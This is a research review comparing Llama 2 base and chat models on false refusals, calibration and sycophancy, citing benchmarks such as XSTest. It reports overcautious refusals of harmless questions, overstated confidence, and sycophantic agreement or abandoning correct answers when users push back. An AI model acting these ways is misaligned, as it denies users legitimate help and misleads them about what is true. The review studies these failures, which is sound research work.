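Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, with 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others ask about violence in a video game or about a historical event. The researchers also made small edits to these questions to produce 200 that a model should refuse, so that it couldn't get a perfect score by answering everything.

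XSTest put all 450 of its questions to the 70B chat model, with and without Meta's default system prompt. The temperature was zero, so the model always picked its most likely next token, and the answers were labelled by hand. A full refusal declines the question. A partial refusal mixes refusing with answering, as when the model objects to "killing time" at an airport and then suggests ways to pass the time there.

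| Questions | With the prompt: full + partial refusal | Without it: full + partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All safe questions (250) | 38% + 21.6% | 14% + 15.6% |
| Safe contexts, such as games and sport | 96% + 4% | 60% + 12% |
| Figures of speech | 12% + 68% | 4% + 32% |
| Definitions | 40% + 16% | 4% + 0% |
| Historical events | 32% + 4% | 4% + 0% |
| Nonsensical discrimination against real groups | 16% + 24% | 4% + 32% |
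| All unsafe questions (200) | 99.5% + 0.5% | 97.5% + 2.5% |

Without the prompt, the number of safe questions that the model fully refused fell from 95 to 35, and the number it refused fully or partially fell from 149 to 74. This is strong evidence that the prompt caused many of the false refusals, because the weights and the questions were the same in both runs.

The prompt did little to make the model safer on the unsafe questions. It raised full refusals from 195 to 199 out of 200, and the model never fully complied, with or without it. But these questions were short and direct, and the model already refused nearly all of them. The prompt might have helped more against disguised requests.

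Some failures suggest that the safety wording wasn't the only part of the prompt that mattered. With the prompt, the model called questions such as how to blow up a balloon "not meaningful" and didn't answer them, but it answered them readily when the prompt was removed. The instruction to explain why a question makes no sense is a likely cause. However, the researchers removed the whole prompt at once, so they couldn't measure the effect of each instruction.

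The researchers chose questions likely to cause false refusals and tested only the largest chat model, so the percentages also don't measure how often Llama 2-Chat refused ordinary users.

Later studies found the same pattern in other models. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) used three sets of harmless questions, including the safe half of XSTest, and found that prompts emphasizing safety made false refusals worse. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take audio input. Safety prompts generally raised their refusal rates and helpfulness prompts tended to lower them, although MiMo-Audio changed little.

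### The same prompt on other models

Meta's human evaluation shows that the prompt also affected a competitor's model. Touvron and colleagues compared the 70B chat model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, with three annotators judging each pair of answers. ChatGPT had no published system prompt, so they gave it Llama 2's. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons and tied 31.5%, so the two models were about level. When they repeated the evaluation without giving ChatGPT a system prompt, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose to 44%.

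ChatGPT therefore did better with Meta's prompt, which is surprising given the trouble the prompt caused for Llama 2-Chat. This is possibly because the annotators had to choose the answer that was more "helpful while also being safe and honest". The prompt lists almost the same qualities, so it may have led ChatGPT to write answers that fit the annotators' criteria.

The change was larger for single questions, where Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to nearly 49%. That difference came from a few sentences of text in front of ChatGPT's input. If the overall figure weights every prompt equally, the rate for longer conversations rose only to about 40%.

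*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) found that Llama 2's prompt raised safety scores across the models tested, including other open models such as Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. A prompt alone can make a model look as though it has had much more safety training. In the XSTest study, Mistral's 7B instruction-tuned model fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe questions without a safety prompt. With a safety prompt from Mistral, it refused 87.5%, and its full refusals of safe questions rose from 0.8% to 9.6%.

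A system prompt with different wording can also reduce false refusals. *Suggested System Prompt*, a repost of Meta's guidance for Llama 4, recommends one for this purpose. In the prompt, Meta describes the model as companionable and confident, and asks it to recognize when people just want to chat or vent.

### How to prompt a base model

A researcher who removes the system prompt must still decide how to prompt the base model. Touvron and colleagues' instructions recommend writing a prompt so that the expected answer is its natural continuation. For example, "The capital of France is" works better than a bare question.

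The simplest way to compare the models is to give both the same raw text. But this text lacks the markers used in the chat model's fine-tuning, and the *SORRY-Bench* result shows that omitting them can weaken refusals. Putting the chat template around both inputs suits the chat model but not the base model, which was never fine-tuned on the markers.

Another option is to put worked examples in the prompt, usually a few questions with their answers. The base model can then continue the pattern, and both models receive the same text. This suits multiple-choice tests, where the researcher only needs the probability of each letter. But if the example answers are all short and confident, the chat model may copy that style and refuse or hedge less than it normally would. That would hide part of the difference the researcher wants to measure.

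The third option is to use each model's own format, with plain text for the base model and the template for the chat model. Meta documents separate formats like these for Llama 3.1. This option is closest to how people use the models, and it is probably the best choice for measuring refusal and output diversity. But the format changes along with the weights, so a result is more convincing if the chat model also shows it on plain text.

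### How a prompt effect passes for a training effect

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) describes refusals whose cause was easy to misjudge. Llama 2-Chat often declined to answer questions from standard reasoning tests, and the researchers attributed this to safety concerns imposed by RLHF. When they replaced the system prompt with one that told the model not to worry and just answer, the refusals disappeared on every dataset except CSQA, a set of commonsense questions, where they became less frequent.

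The original prompt may have caused many of these refusals. But the new prompt also urged the model to answer, which could have overcome a habit learned in training. A run with no system prompt would have helped distinguish these explanations.

A full comparison requires testing both models with and without the prompt. The numbers below are invented examples of the percentage of harmless requests each model refuses.

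| Invented refusal rates | No system prompt | Default system prompt | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 6% | +4 points |
| Chat model | 12% | 40% | +28 points |
| Effect of training | +10 points | +34 points | |

Suppose one research group tests the base model without a system prompt and the chat model with the default one. It finds a difference of $40 - 2 = 38$ points and reports that Meta's training caused it. A second group tests the same models, both without a system prompt, and finds a difference of $12 - 2 = 10$ points. The first group's measurements are correct, but it attributed to training a difference that depended heavily on the system prompt.

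It would also be wrong to say that the prompt caused the other 28 points by itself. The same prompt adds only 4 points to the base model. The total breaks down as

$$38 = \underbrace{10}_{\text{training alone}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{prompt alone}} + \underbrace{24}_{\text{both together}}$$

The last 24 points appear only when the trained model receives the prompt. This would happen if, for example, training had taught the model to follow system prompts closely. The 10-point figure is the better answer to how the models differ without a prompt, and 38 is the better answer to how the original release behaved with Meta's default settings.

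XSTest reports Llama 2 results only for the chat model, with full refusal rates of 14% without the default system prompt and 38% with it. To get matching figures for the base model, a researcher could give it the same questions with and without the system prompt's instruction written above them as plain text. The answers might be hard to score, however, because an off-topic answer is neither a refusal nor compliance.

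### Why deleting the prompt doesn't undo the training

Meta also trained safety instructions into the chat model's weights. In safety context distillation, it generated answers with a safety instruction present and then trained the model to give similar answers without it. If $x$ is the user's message, $s$ is the safety instruction and $y$ is the answer, the aim of this step is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \approx \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s, x)$$

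The new model should respond to the message alone as the old model did to the message and the instruction $s$. Deleting the default system prompt does not affect $s$, which is no longer in the input. While Meta still used the default prompt, the chat model received its safety instructions both through training and as text in the input.

This helps to explain why, without the prompt, the 70B model still fully refused 35 of the 250 safe XSTest questions and partially refused another 39. It explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers. Röttger and colleagues suggest that words such as "killing" may have appeared mostly in unsafe contexts during safety training, so the model learned to react to the word instead of its meaning. These refusals can't be attributed to distillation alone, since Meta's supervised examples and preference comparisons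 also included safety material.

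## Calibration: does the chat model know less well when it is right?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Pretraining tends to produce this match. Suppose a certain token comes next in a fraction $q$ of similar passages, and the model gives it probability $p$. The average loss is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

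which is lowest at $p = q$, so training pushes the model's probabilities towards the true frequencies. Preference optimization has no such pull. It makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the chance that they are true.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that poor calibration after preference training was first observed in OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The Llama 2 pairs let outside researchers look for the same change in models they could download.

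### Scoring calibration

The most common score is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts a model's $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, then compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{Acc}(B_m) - \text{Conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses ten bins of equal width, a common choice.

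As an example, suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers at 0.6 confidence, of which 55% are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$$

On average, the model's confidence is 11 percentage points too high.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question. It is right a quarter of the time, so its ECE is zero, but it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong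 one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In the example with 100 questions, the AUROC is 0.61. If the model lowered its two confidence levels to 0.75 and 0.55, its ECE would fall to zero, but the AUROC would stay at 0.61 because the answers would still rank in the same order. ECE is therefore the measure to use for whether a chat model is overconfident, and AUROC for whether its confidence has become a worse guide to which answers are right.

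ECE also depends on the choice of bins. When Xiao and colleagues switched from 10 bins to 14, the ECE of one 7B model on one test fell from 0.133 to 0.091. Small differences in ECE between two models deserve little weight unless they appear on several tests.

### Three sources of confidence

Researchers can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities, from repeated samples, or from what it writes about itself. Token probabilities suit multiple-choice tests. The researcher takes the probability the model gives to each letter and rescales the results to add up to 1:

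$$\hat{p}_j(x) = \frac{\pi(j \mid x)}{\sum_{j' \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \pi(j' \mid x)}$$

A free-form answer can state the same fact in many wordings, each with its own probability, so a researcher can instead sample several answers to one question and use their agreement as the measure of confidence. The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works even for closed models whose probabilities are hidden. But a base model may not answer such a request sensibly, so this method is poor for comparing base and chat models.

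Training could change one kind of confidence without changing the others. A chat model might learn to write "Confidence: 9" after nearly every answer while the probabilities it assigns to its answers stay much the same.

### The Llama 2 7B case study

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) used repeated samples to compare the 7B base and chat models. They took the first 1,000 questions from the validation sets of TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions with short answers. To test whether a model's confidence depends on a question's meaning or its exact wording, they also prepared paraphrases. For example, "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" could become "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?"

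Cox and colleagues had each model answer each question 12 times, either with a single wording or with the answers divided among two, three, four or six wordings. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade the answers, and ran everything five times.

To measure disagreement, they turned each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that answers with similar meanings lay close together. The total variance of the 12 embeddings, $U_t$, is the model's uncertainty about the question. It splits into two parts:

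$$U_t = U_a + U_e$$

$U_a$ is the average spread among answers to the same wording, and $U_e$ is the spread between the average answers to different wordings. A model that responds only to meaning should give similar answers to every paraphrase, so $U_e$ should be small.

The table gives the AUROC, multiplied by 100, when total variance is used to predict whether an answer is right.

| Wordings × answers to each | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
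|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 87.5 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 68.1 |
| 2 × 6 | 87.8 | 81.8 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| 3 × 4 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 71.6 |
| 4 × 3 | 88.1 | 82.5 | 77.9 | 72.9 |
| 6 × 2 | 88.1 | 83.6 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

With one wording, the chat model's agreement with itself was a clearly worse guide to whether it was right than the base model's. The chat model scored 8.3 points lower on TriviaQA and 9.7 points lower on Natural Questions. The standard deviation across the five runs was never above 0.7, so random sampling of the answers doesn't explain these gaps.

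Paraphrasing closed about half of the gap. Using six wordings instead of one raised the chat model's AUROC by 4.4 and 5.0 points, but the base model's by only 0.6 and 0.1. This is good evidence that the chat model is more sensitive to wording, because if wording made no difference to a model, spreading its 12 answers over six wordings instead of one wouldn't change the AUROC.

Cox and colleagues also measure sensitivity directly, as the share of the variance that comes from differences between wordings:

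$$\rho_u = \frac{U_e + \epsilon}{U_t + 2\epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon = 0.0001$ prevents division by zero. Even a model that ignores wording would score above zero, because the average of a few random answers varies by chance. With $n_s$ answers to each wording, the expected share is about $1/n_s$, which is the chance level in the next table.

| Wordings × answers to each | Chance level | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
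|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% |
| 3 × 4 | 25.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% |

The chat model has the higher share in every comparison, which Cox and colleagues take as further evidence that it is sensitive to wording. However, the formula may exaggerate the difference. If all 12 answers to a question are the same, $U_e$ and $U_t$ are both zero and $\rho_u$ is $\epsilon/2\epsilon$, or 50%. A model that never varied its answers would therefore score 50%, well above the chance level in most rows. If the chat model repeats itself more often than the base model, that alone will raise its average share.

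The gap in each row fits this explanation fairly well. If unanimous answers caused the whole difference, the gap should shrink roughly in proportion to the distance between the chance level and 50%. On TriviaQA, it would fall from the observed 4.0 points with two wordings to 3.0, 2.0 and zero. The actual gaps are 2.7, 2.1 and 0.7. A real difference in sensitivity would shrink much less, to about 2.4 points with six wordings. Natural Questions shows a similar pattern. These are only averages, and confirming the explanation would require results for individual questions, but the AUROC gains look like the stronger evidence that wording affects the chat model more.

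### What else could produce the gap

In their conclusion, Cox and colleagues write that models "post-trained with RLHF are particularly prompt-sensitive", but in their case study they say only that post-training may cause the problem. Their evidence supports only the more cautious claim, because they tested just the two released models, which differ by supervised fine-tuning and safety tuning as well as several rounds of RLHF.

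Distillation is a particular concern when testing factual knowledge. The 7B chat model learned from the 70B model's answers, which may have taught it to guess confidently about facts it didn't know. That could lower its AUROC even if selecting answers with a reward model did no harm. The 70B pair doesn't have this confound, but the case study covers only the 7B pair.

Sampling temperature may also have affected the two models unequally. A temperature of 0.6 makes likely answers even more likely. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a chat model gives one single-token answer with probability 0.97 and another with probability 0.03. All 12 of its samples would be the first answer 69% of the time at that temperature, and 96% of the time at 0.6. A base model that splits 80 to 20 between the same answers at a temperature of 1 would still give both in about two thirds of cases at 0.6. The chat model's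 probabilities might therefore contain useful information about its uncertainty that 12 samples at 0.6 rarely reveal. Reading the token probabilities directly would avoid this problem.

Format is another possible cause. Cox and colleagues don't report the prompts for the Llama models, or whether they used the chat template and a system prompt. A chat model that opens with a polite sentence or declines to answer will produce different embeddings from a base model that writes a name and stops. If the chat model declined the same question 12 times, the method would count this as high confidence in a wrong answer. Cox and colleagues also don't report the accuracy of either Llama model, so it is hard to tell whether the two models failed on the same kinds of question.

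The gaps of eight and ten points are still large, and they appear on both datasets. But at least some of the difference could come from how the researchers drew and compared the answers, and the part that comes from training has several possible causes.

### Supervised fine-tuning followed by PPO

Zhu and colleagues ran each training stage themselves, so they could measure calibration after each one. They started from Meta's original Llama 7B model, the predecessor of Llama 2 7B. For the supervised stage they used either Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, or conversations written by volunteers for the OpenAssistant project. They kept the datasets the same size and trained for three epochs. They then ran PPO on a model tuned with Alpaca, using a reward model trained on answers that GPT-4 had ranked.

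Token probabilities served as the measure of confidence on three tasks. The first two were predicting the next token of ordinary text and predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text. The third was MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with five worked examples in the prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning generally raised ECE, and longer training raised it more. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it most. OpenAssistant data raised it less, and after one epoch the model trained on it was better calibrated than the base model on MMLU, though this didn't last. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca's answers are too alike, and those answers do form tighter clusters in a map of sentence embeddings. Accuracy stayed broadly stable, so the rise in ECE came mainly from changes in confidence.

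PPO caused no significant further increase in expected calibration error (ECE), and three epochs of it were no worse than one. Zhu and colleagues present the ECE results as a bar chart, so the exact size of each change is hard to read. But the direction is clear, and it is the opposite of what one would expect if RLHF were the main cause of poor calibration.

The PPO runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. The same study's supervised experiments show that LoRA protects calibration, with ECE often rising by only about 0.001 as training went on. PPO may therefore have looked harmless partly because LoRA kept the model close to where it started. A fairer comparison would use full fine-tuning in both stages, or LoRA in both.

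The result also applies only loosely to Llama 2. Meta trained for two epochs on human-written examples, which probably resemble the OpenAssistant data more than Alpaca, so its supervised stage may have harmed calibration less. Meta's RLHF stage was mostly rejection sampling, which Zhu and colleagues didn't test. Rejection sampling can turn a reward model's slight preference into near certainty, so it could plausibly cause overconfidence without ordinary supervised data or PPO.

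### Confidence in the model's own words

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. They compared supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with the same models after PPO, and the 7B Tulu 2 model before and after DPO. The Tulu comparison is especially relevant here because both models come from the Llama 2 7B base. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the supervised models used a wider range of ratings, while the models with preference training mostly gave ratings near the top.

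They write that PPO worsened calibration, raising ECE and lowering AUROC. But in their results table, ECE fell for Llama 3 in nine of the 12 comparisons (six tests, each with direct answers and with written reasoning). The table below gives the direct-answer results.

| Llama 3 8B, direct answers | Accuracy, SFT → PPO | ECE, SFT → PPO | Accuracy + ECE, SFT → PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.122 → 0.110 | 0.861 → 0.884 | 0.983 → 0.994 |
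| SciQ (science) | 0.873 → 0.911 | 0.093 → 0.068 | 0.966 → 0.979 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.718 → 0.764 | 0.208 → 0.173 | 0.926 → 0.937 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.411 → 0.465 | 0.461 → 0.425 | 0.873 → 0.890 |
| Object counting | 0.483 → 0.491 | 0.505 → 0.508 | 0.988 → 0.999 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.480 → 0.505 | 0.431 → 0.408 | 0.911 → 0.912 |

The last column helps explain the disagreement. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the accuracy back gives its average confidence. (If some bins are underconfident, the sum is a little too high.) By this estimate, stated confidence rose on all six tests, both with and without written reasoning. ECE often fell anyway because accuracy rose by more. On GSM8K with written reasoning, for example, estimated confidence rose from 0.985 to 0.996, but accuracy rose from 0.548 to 0.739, so ECE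 fell from 0.437 to 0.257.

PPO therefore seems to have made the Llama 3 model express only slightly more confidence, since the supervised model was already near the top of the scale. The results for Mistral fit the written claim better. With direct answers, ECE rose on five of the six tests, though never by more than 0.017. AUROC fell on five of six tests for Llama 3, but most values were between 0.5 and 0.6 both before and after PPO, so the ratings were little help in identifying correct answers at either stage.

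Leng and colleagues also looked for a cause in the reward models. They made two copies of each answer they took from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and attached a random high confidence rating (7 to 10) to one and a random low rating (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently gave a better score to the copy with the high rating, even when people had rejected the answer. The bias was weaker without a prompt asking for a confidence rating, but it didn't disappear.

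They then tested whether this bias affects training. They trained two models with PPO on the same prompts, one using an ordinary reward model and the other using a corrected one, trained to give higher scores to high ratings on good answers and low ratings on bad ones. For Llama 3 with direct answers, the corrected reward model led to lower ECE on all six tests, including 0.121 rather than 0.222 on CommonsenseQA, while accuracy differed little on most tests. This is the strongest causal evidence in these studies that preference optimization can affect calibration, because the reward model was the only difference between the runs. It also suggests that the harm depends on what the reward model rewards and isn't inherent to PPO.

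These results are compatible with those of Zhu and colleagues, who measured token probabilities and found that the supervised stage caused the miscalibration. A model can learn to write higher confidence ratings while the probabilities of its answers barely change. Leng and colleagues also started from supervised models, so they couldn't tell how much the supervised stage had already changed calibration. Together, the studies make it hard to attribute every kind of miscalibration to one stage.

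### Preference collapse and how to repair it

Xiao and colleagues explain poor calibration through "preference collapse", in which a model favours the preferred answer far more strongly than people do. The PPO objective shows how this can happen. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reward model learns this correctly. In the standard model of preferences, A's reward is then higher by $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. If A and B start out equally likely, the optimum of RLHF with penalty $\beta$ makes A more likely than B by a factor of

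$$\exp(0.85/\beta)$$

With $\beta = 1$, the model chooses A 70% of the time, just as people do, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it chooses A more than 99.9% of the time. These numbers don't apply directly to Llama 2, since Meta rescaled its rewards and stopped training early, but a weak penalty still tends to make a model choose the preferred answer more often than people do.

Xiao and colleagues argue that this habit carries over to multiple-choice tests, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct. They measured ECE between 0.142 and 0.201 for four chat models on a mixture of three tests. But they picked these models partly for their poor calibration, and left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B, whose calibration they found decent. This selection weakens their claim that the problem is universal.

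One of the four, Vicuna 7B (ECE 0.142), is also an awkward example of preference collapse. It is fine-tuned from the Llama 2 base, and Xiao and colleagues label it an RLHF model, but their appendix describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared online. If that description is complete, a Llama 2 model can be poorly calibrated without any preference optimization of its own, though Vicuna may have learned overconfidence from the responses of a chatbot trained with RLHF. Without the base model's ECE on the same questions, we also can't tell how much the fine-tuning changed calibration.

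Poor calibration is fairly simple to repair. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned each chat model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, computing the loss only on the answer. ECE fell from 0.142 to 0.038 for Vicuna and from 0.195 to 0.024 for Tulu 3 8B, a DPO model built on Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose slightly in both. Calibration also improved on ARC-Challenge, a science test outside the training data, where Tulu 3's ECE fell from 0.121 to 0.069.

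In another version, they also trained on the text of the questions and added a penalty for calibration error. Tulu 3's accuracy on the original tests rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE fell only to 0.090. They explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration that depends on a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Below the threshold, improving calibration need not reduce accuracy, but above it some calibration error is unavoidable. They leave open where the threshold lies for a real model.

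Temperature scaling, which takes less compute than fine-tuning, also worked quite well. It divides the model's scores for the possible answers by one number chosen using separate data, which softens the probabilities without changing the most likely answer. This cut Vicuna's ECE to 0.060 and Tulu 3's to 0.113. On ARC-Challenge it did slightly better than fine-tuning for both models. A good part of the miscalibration therefore came from the scale of the scores, and a user could correct it without retraining the model.

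### What the Llama 2 pair supports

The case study by Cox and colleagues supports, with reasonable confidence, the narrow conclusion that agreement between sampled answers is a worse guide to correctness for the 7B chat model than for the base model when both answer factual questions at a temperature of 0.6. The chat model's answers also depended more on how the question was worded. A user who wants to judge a chat model's confidence from repeated samples should probably also vary the wording.

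The study doesn't show that Llama 2-Chat is overconfident, because AUROC measures only how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It also gives no figure for the larger models. Zhu and colleagues found that ECE fell steadily with size in the Llama 2 family, so the 70B pair might behave differently. Researchers could fill both gaps with the released weights by giving the two models in each pair the same multiple-choice questions and reporting accuracy, ECE and AUROC, with and without the chat template.

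That would still leave open which stage caused the change. Results on the first Llama model make supervised fine-tuning at least as plausible a cause as preference optimization for the change in token probabilities. There is better evidence that preference training caused the change in stated confidence, and the Tulu 2 comparison shows this effect in a model built on Llama 2. But Tulu 2 was trained with DPO on different data, so we can't use it to tell how much of the change in Llama 2-Chat came from Meta's RLHF.

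## Sycophancy: does the chat model agree with users more than the base model?

Cox and colleagues found that the 7B chat model's answers depended more on the wording of a question than the base model's did. That wording can also reveal what the user believes. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Many researchers blame preference training for it, since people may favour answers that agree with them. The Llama 2 pairs could have tested this directly, but most researchers measured only the chat models. The closest comparison with the base models used leading survey questions, which swayed the chat models less.

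### How researchers test for sycophancy

Researchers usually test for sycophancy by asking a model the same question with and without a sign of what the user thinks. The first test in the table below comes from Perez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the last four.

| Test | What the user does | Sycophantic result |
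|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | Describes themselves and their views, then asks about a disputed claim | The model picks the option that fits the user's views |
| Suggested answer | Adds "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X is wrong | Accuracy falls |
| Challenge | Replies to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | The model gives up the correct answer |
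| Feedback | Asks for comments on a poem, argument or maths solution and mentions liking it or having written it | The comments are more positive than without the remark |
| Mistaken attribution | Asks for an analysis of a famous poem but names the wrong poet | The model repeats the wrong name, though it can identify the real poet |

A model can have good reason to change its answer when a user disagrees, because the disagreement is some evidence of a mistake and worth checking. Tests with known answers are therefore easier to interpret, because they show whether the new answer is closer to the truth.

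### Why a base model might agree

A base model continues text, and in ordinary text, agreement often follows an opinion. People on discussion sites, for example, tend to talk to others who share their views. If 70% of the replies in similar passages agree with the previous comment, a well-calibrated base model should give agreement a probability of 70%. This prediction is accurate and doesn't require any tendency to please. The same model might predict disagreement if the text looked like a debate.

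A claim can also be evidence of what comes next. If a passage quotes a professor saying the answer to a question is B, the answer printed below is more likely to be B.

To tell whether preference training made a chat model more sycophantic, we need the base model's score as well. If both models side with the user 70% of the time, the training may not have increased sycophancy at all.

### The dispute over base models

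Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy on their opinion questions grew with model size but hardly depended on the amount of RLHF. Models that had only been pretrained already showed it. They suggested that the cause could be online conversations between people with similar views.

In 2023 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran the part of the test about opinions on language research with OpenAI's models. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) cite this rerun in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* as evidence against the earlier finding, because OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy. The base model davinci gave the answer that matched the user's view an average probability of 53.7%, where 50% is chance, and a newer base model, davinci-002, gave it 53.5%. Larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. Two later models with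 further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, clearly sided with users. An earlier one, text-davinci-001, did so much less, although OpenAI had used the same type of fine-tuning on it as on text-davinci-002. The fine-tuning data therefore seem to have mattered as well as the method.

One objection was that nostalgebraist had used a different statistic from Perez and colleagues, who counted the questions on which the sycophantic answer was the more likely one. Instead, nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of that answer. A model that gives the sycophantic answer a 55% probability on every question scores 55% by the average and 100% by the count. But when nostalgebraist recalculated the results by counting, they were very similar.

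Another objection was that the rerun had left out the words "I believe the best answer is", which ended Anthropic's prompt. Adding them raised davinci's average to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6%, so the wording couldn't explain the disagreement either. Some readers also wondered whether Anthropic's zero-step model had already learned from examples of a polite assistant, but Perez said it hadn't.

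The most likely remaining explanation is that the base models differed, perhaps because of their pretraining data. We can't infer a score for the Llama 2 base models from either set of results.

### Agreeing at once and giving in later

Yao and colleagues argue that part of the confusion comes from treating two behaviours as one. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models, including Llama 3.1 but not Llama 2, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. In some runs the prompt contained a claim about the answer, and in others the user objected after the model answered.

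They also separated the influence of a claim from how firmly the model held its answer. Let $\hat{a}$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the answer that the user suggests. The model's lead before the suggestion is

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p(\hat{a}) - \log p(x)$$

The push is how much the suggestion shrinks this lead. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least $\text{gap}_0$, the starting lead. Suppose a base model starts with a lead of 1, which makes its own answer 2.7 times as likely as $x$, and a chat model starts with a lead of 4, which makes its own answer 55 times as likely. A push of 2 changes the base model's answer but not the chat model's, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Counting changed answers would make the chat model look less sycophantic when it was only more certain of its original answer.

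Further training made the models more certain. It increased the top answer's typical lead over the second-ranked answer by a factor of between two and twenty, with little change in accuracy on most tests. The relative influence of different speakers stayed much the same. For example, a professor's claim moved both base and released models more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each model family and dataset, and the difference went in the same direction in the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases. They conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining. But part of the effect is simpler than deference, since a sentence that only mentioned an option, without endorsing it, had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

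When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. They gave up no more than 20% in nearly every group of questions, apart from those on which Qwen2.5 was least confident. The released models generally gave up more than half of the answers they were least confident in, and between 6% and 52% of even those they were most confident in.

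*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) also suggests that base models tend to keep their positions. In its debate test, when the model first took the assigned side, the Llama 3.1 8B base model kept to it in the second turn 94% of the time, and Qwen2.5 7B did so 71% of the time. But Yao and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which smaller base models abandoned about half their answers under a simple challenge.

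The stage that caused the change also varied. In the Tülu 3 family, the supervised model gave in most often and DPO lowered the rate, while in the OLMo 2 family the rate rose with each stage, including DPO. A chat model that gives in more often than its base model could therefore have learned to do so before any preference training.

Yao and colleagues say the distinction explains much of the disagreement among earlier studies. It helps explain why studies of opinions and studies of challenges reached different conclusions about base models, but it doesn't explain the original dispute between Perez and nostalgebraist, who both used opinions stated in the prompt.

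### What researchers measured on Llama 2

Sharma and colleagues tested the 70B chat model alongside two Claude and two GPT models. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2-Chat's accuracy fell the most of the five, by up to 27%. This is good evidence that the chat model was sycophantic in 2023, but it can't show whether Meta's training caused the sycophancy, because the study didn't test the base model.

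Two other studies are more informative about model size than about training. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), which challenged models on their answers, larger Llama 2 models were no less sycophantic than smaller ones. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) reports more sycophancy in Llama 2 at 70B than at 7B. It also reports that some models without preference training, including versions of Falcon and Yi, tended to disagree with users' stated views. That would fit the theory that preference training causes sycophancy, but these models differ from Llama 2-Chat in much more than one training stage. A model that regularly disagrees is also still responding to the user's opinion, since a model that ignored the opinion would not tend to agree or disagree with it.

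In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) changed the chat models' behaviour without retraining them. They took multiple-choice questions with one sycophantic option and recorded the model's internal activity with each option filled in. The average difference in activity between the sycophantic option and the others gave them a "steering vector", which they could add or subtract while the model was writing. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, adding the vector made the 7B chat model call this a great idea, while subtracting it made the model object on health grounds.

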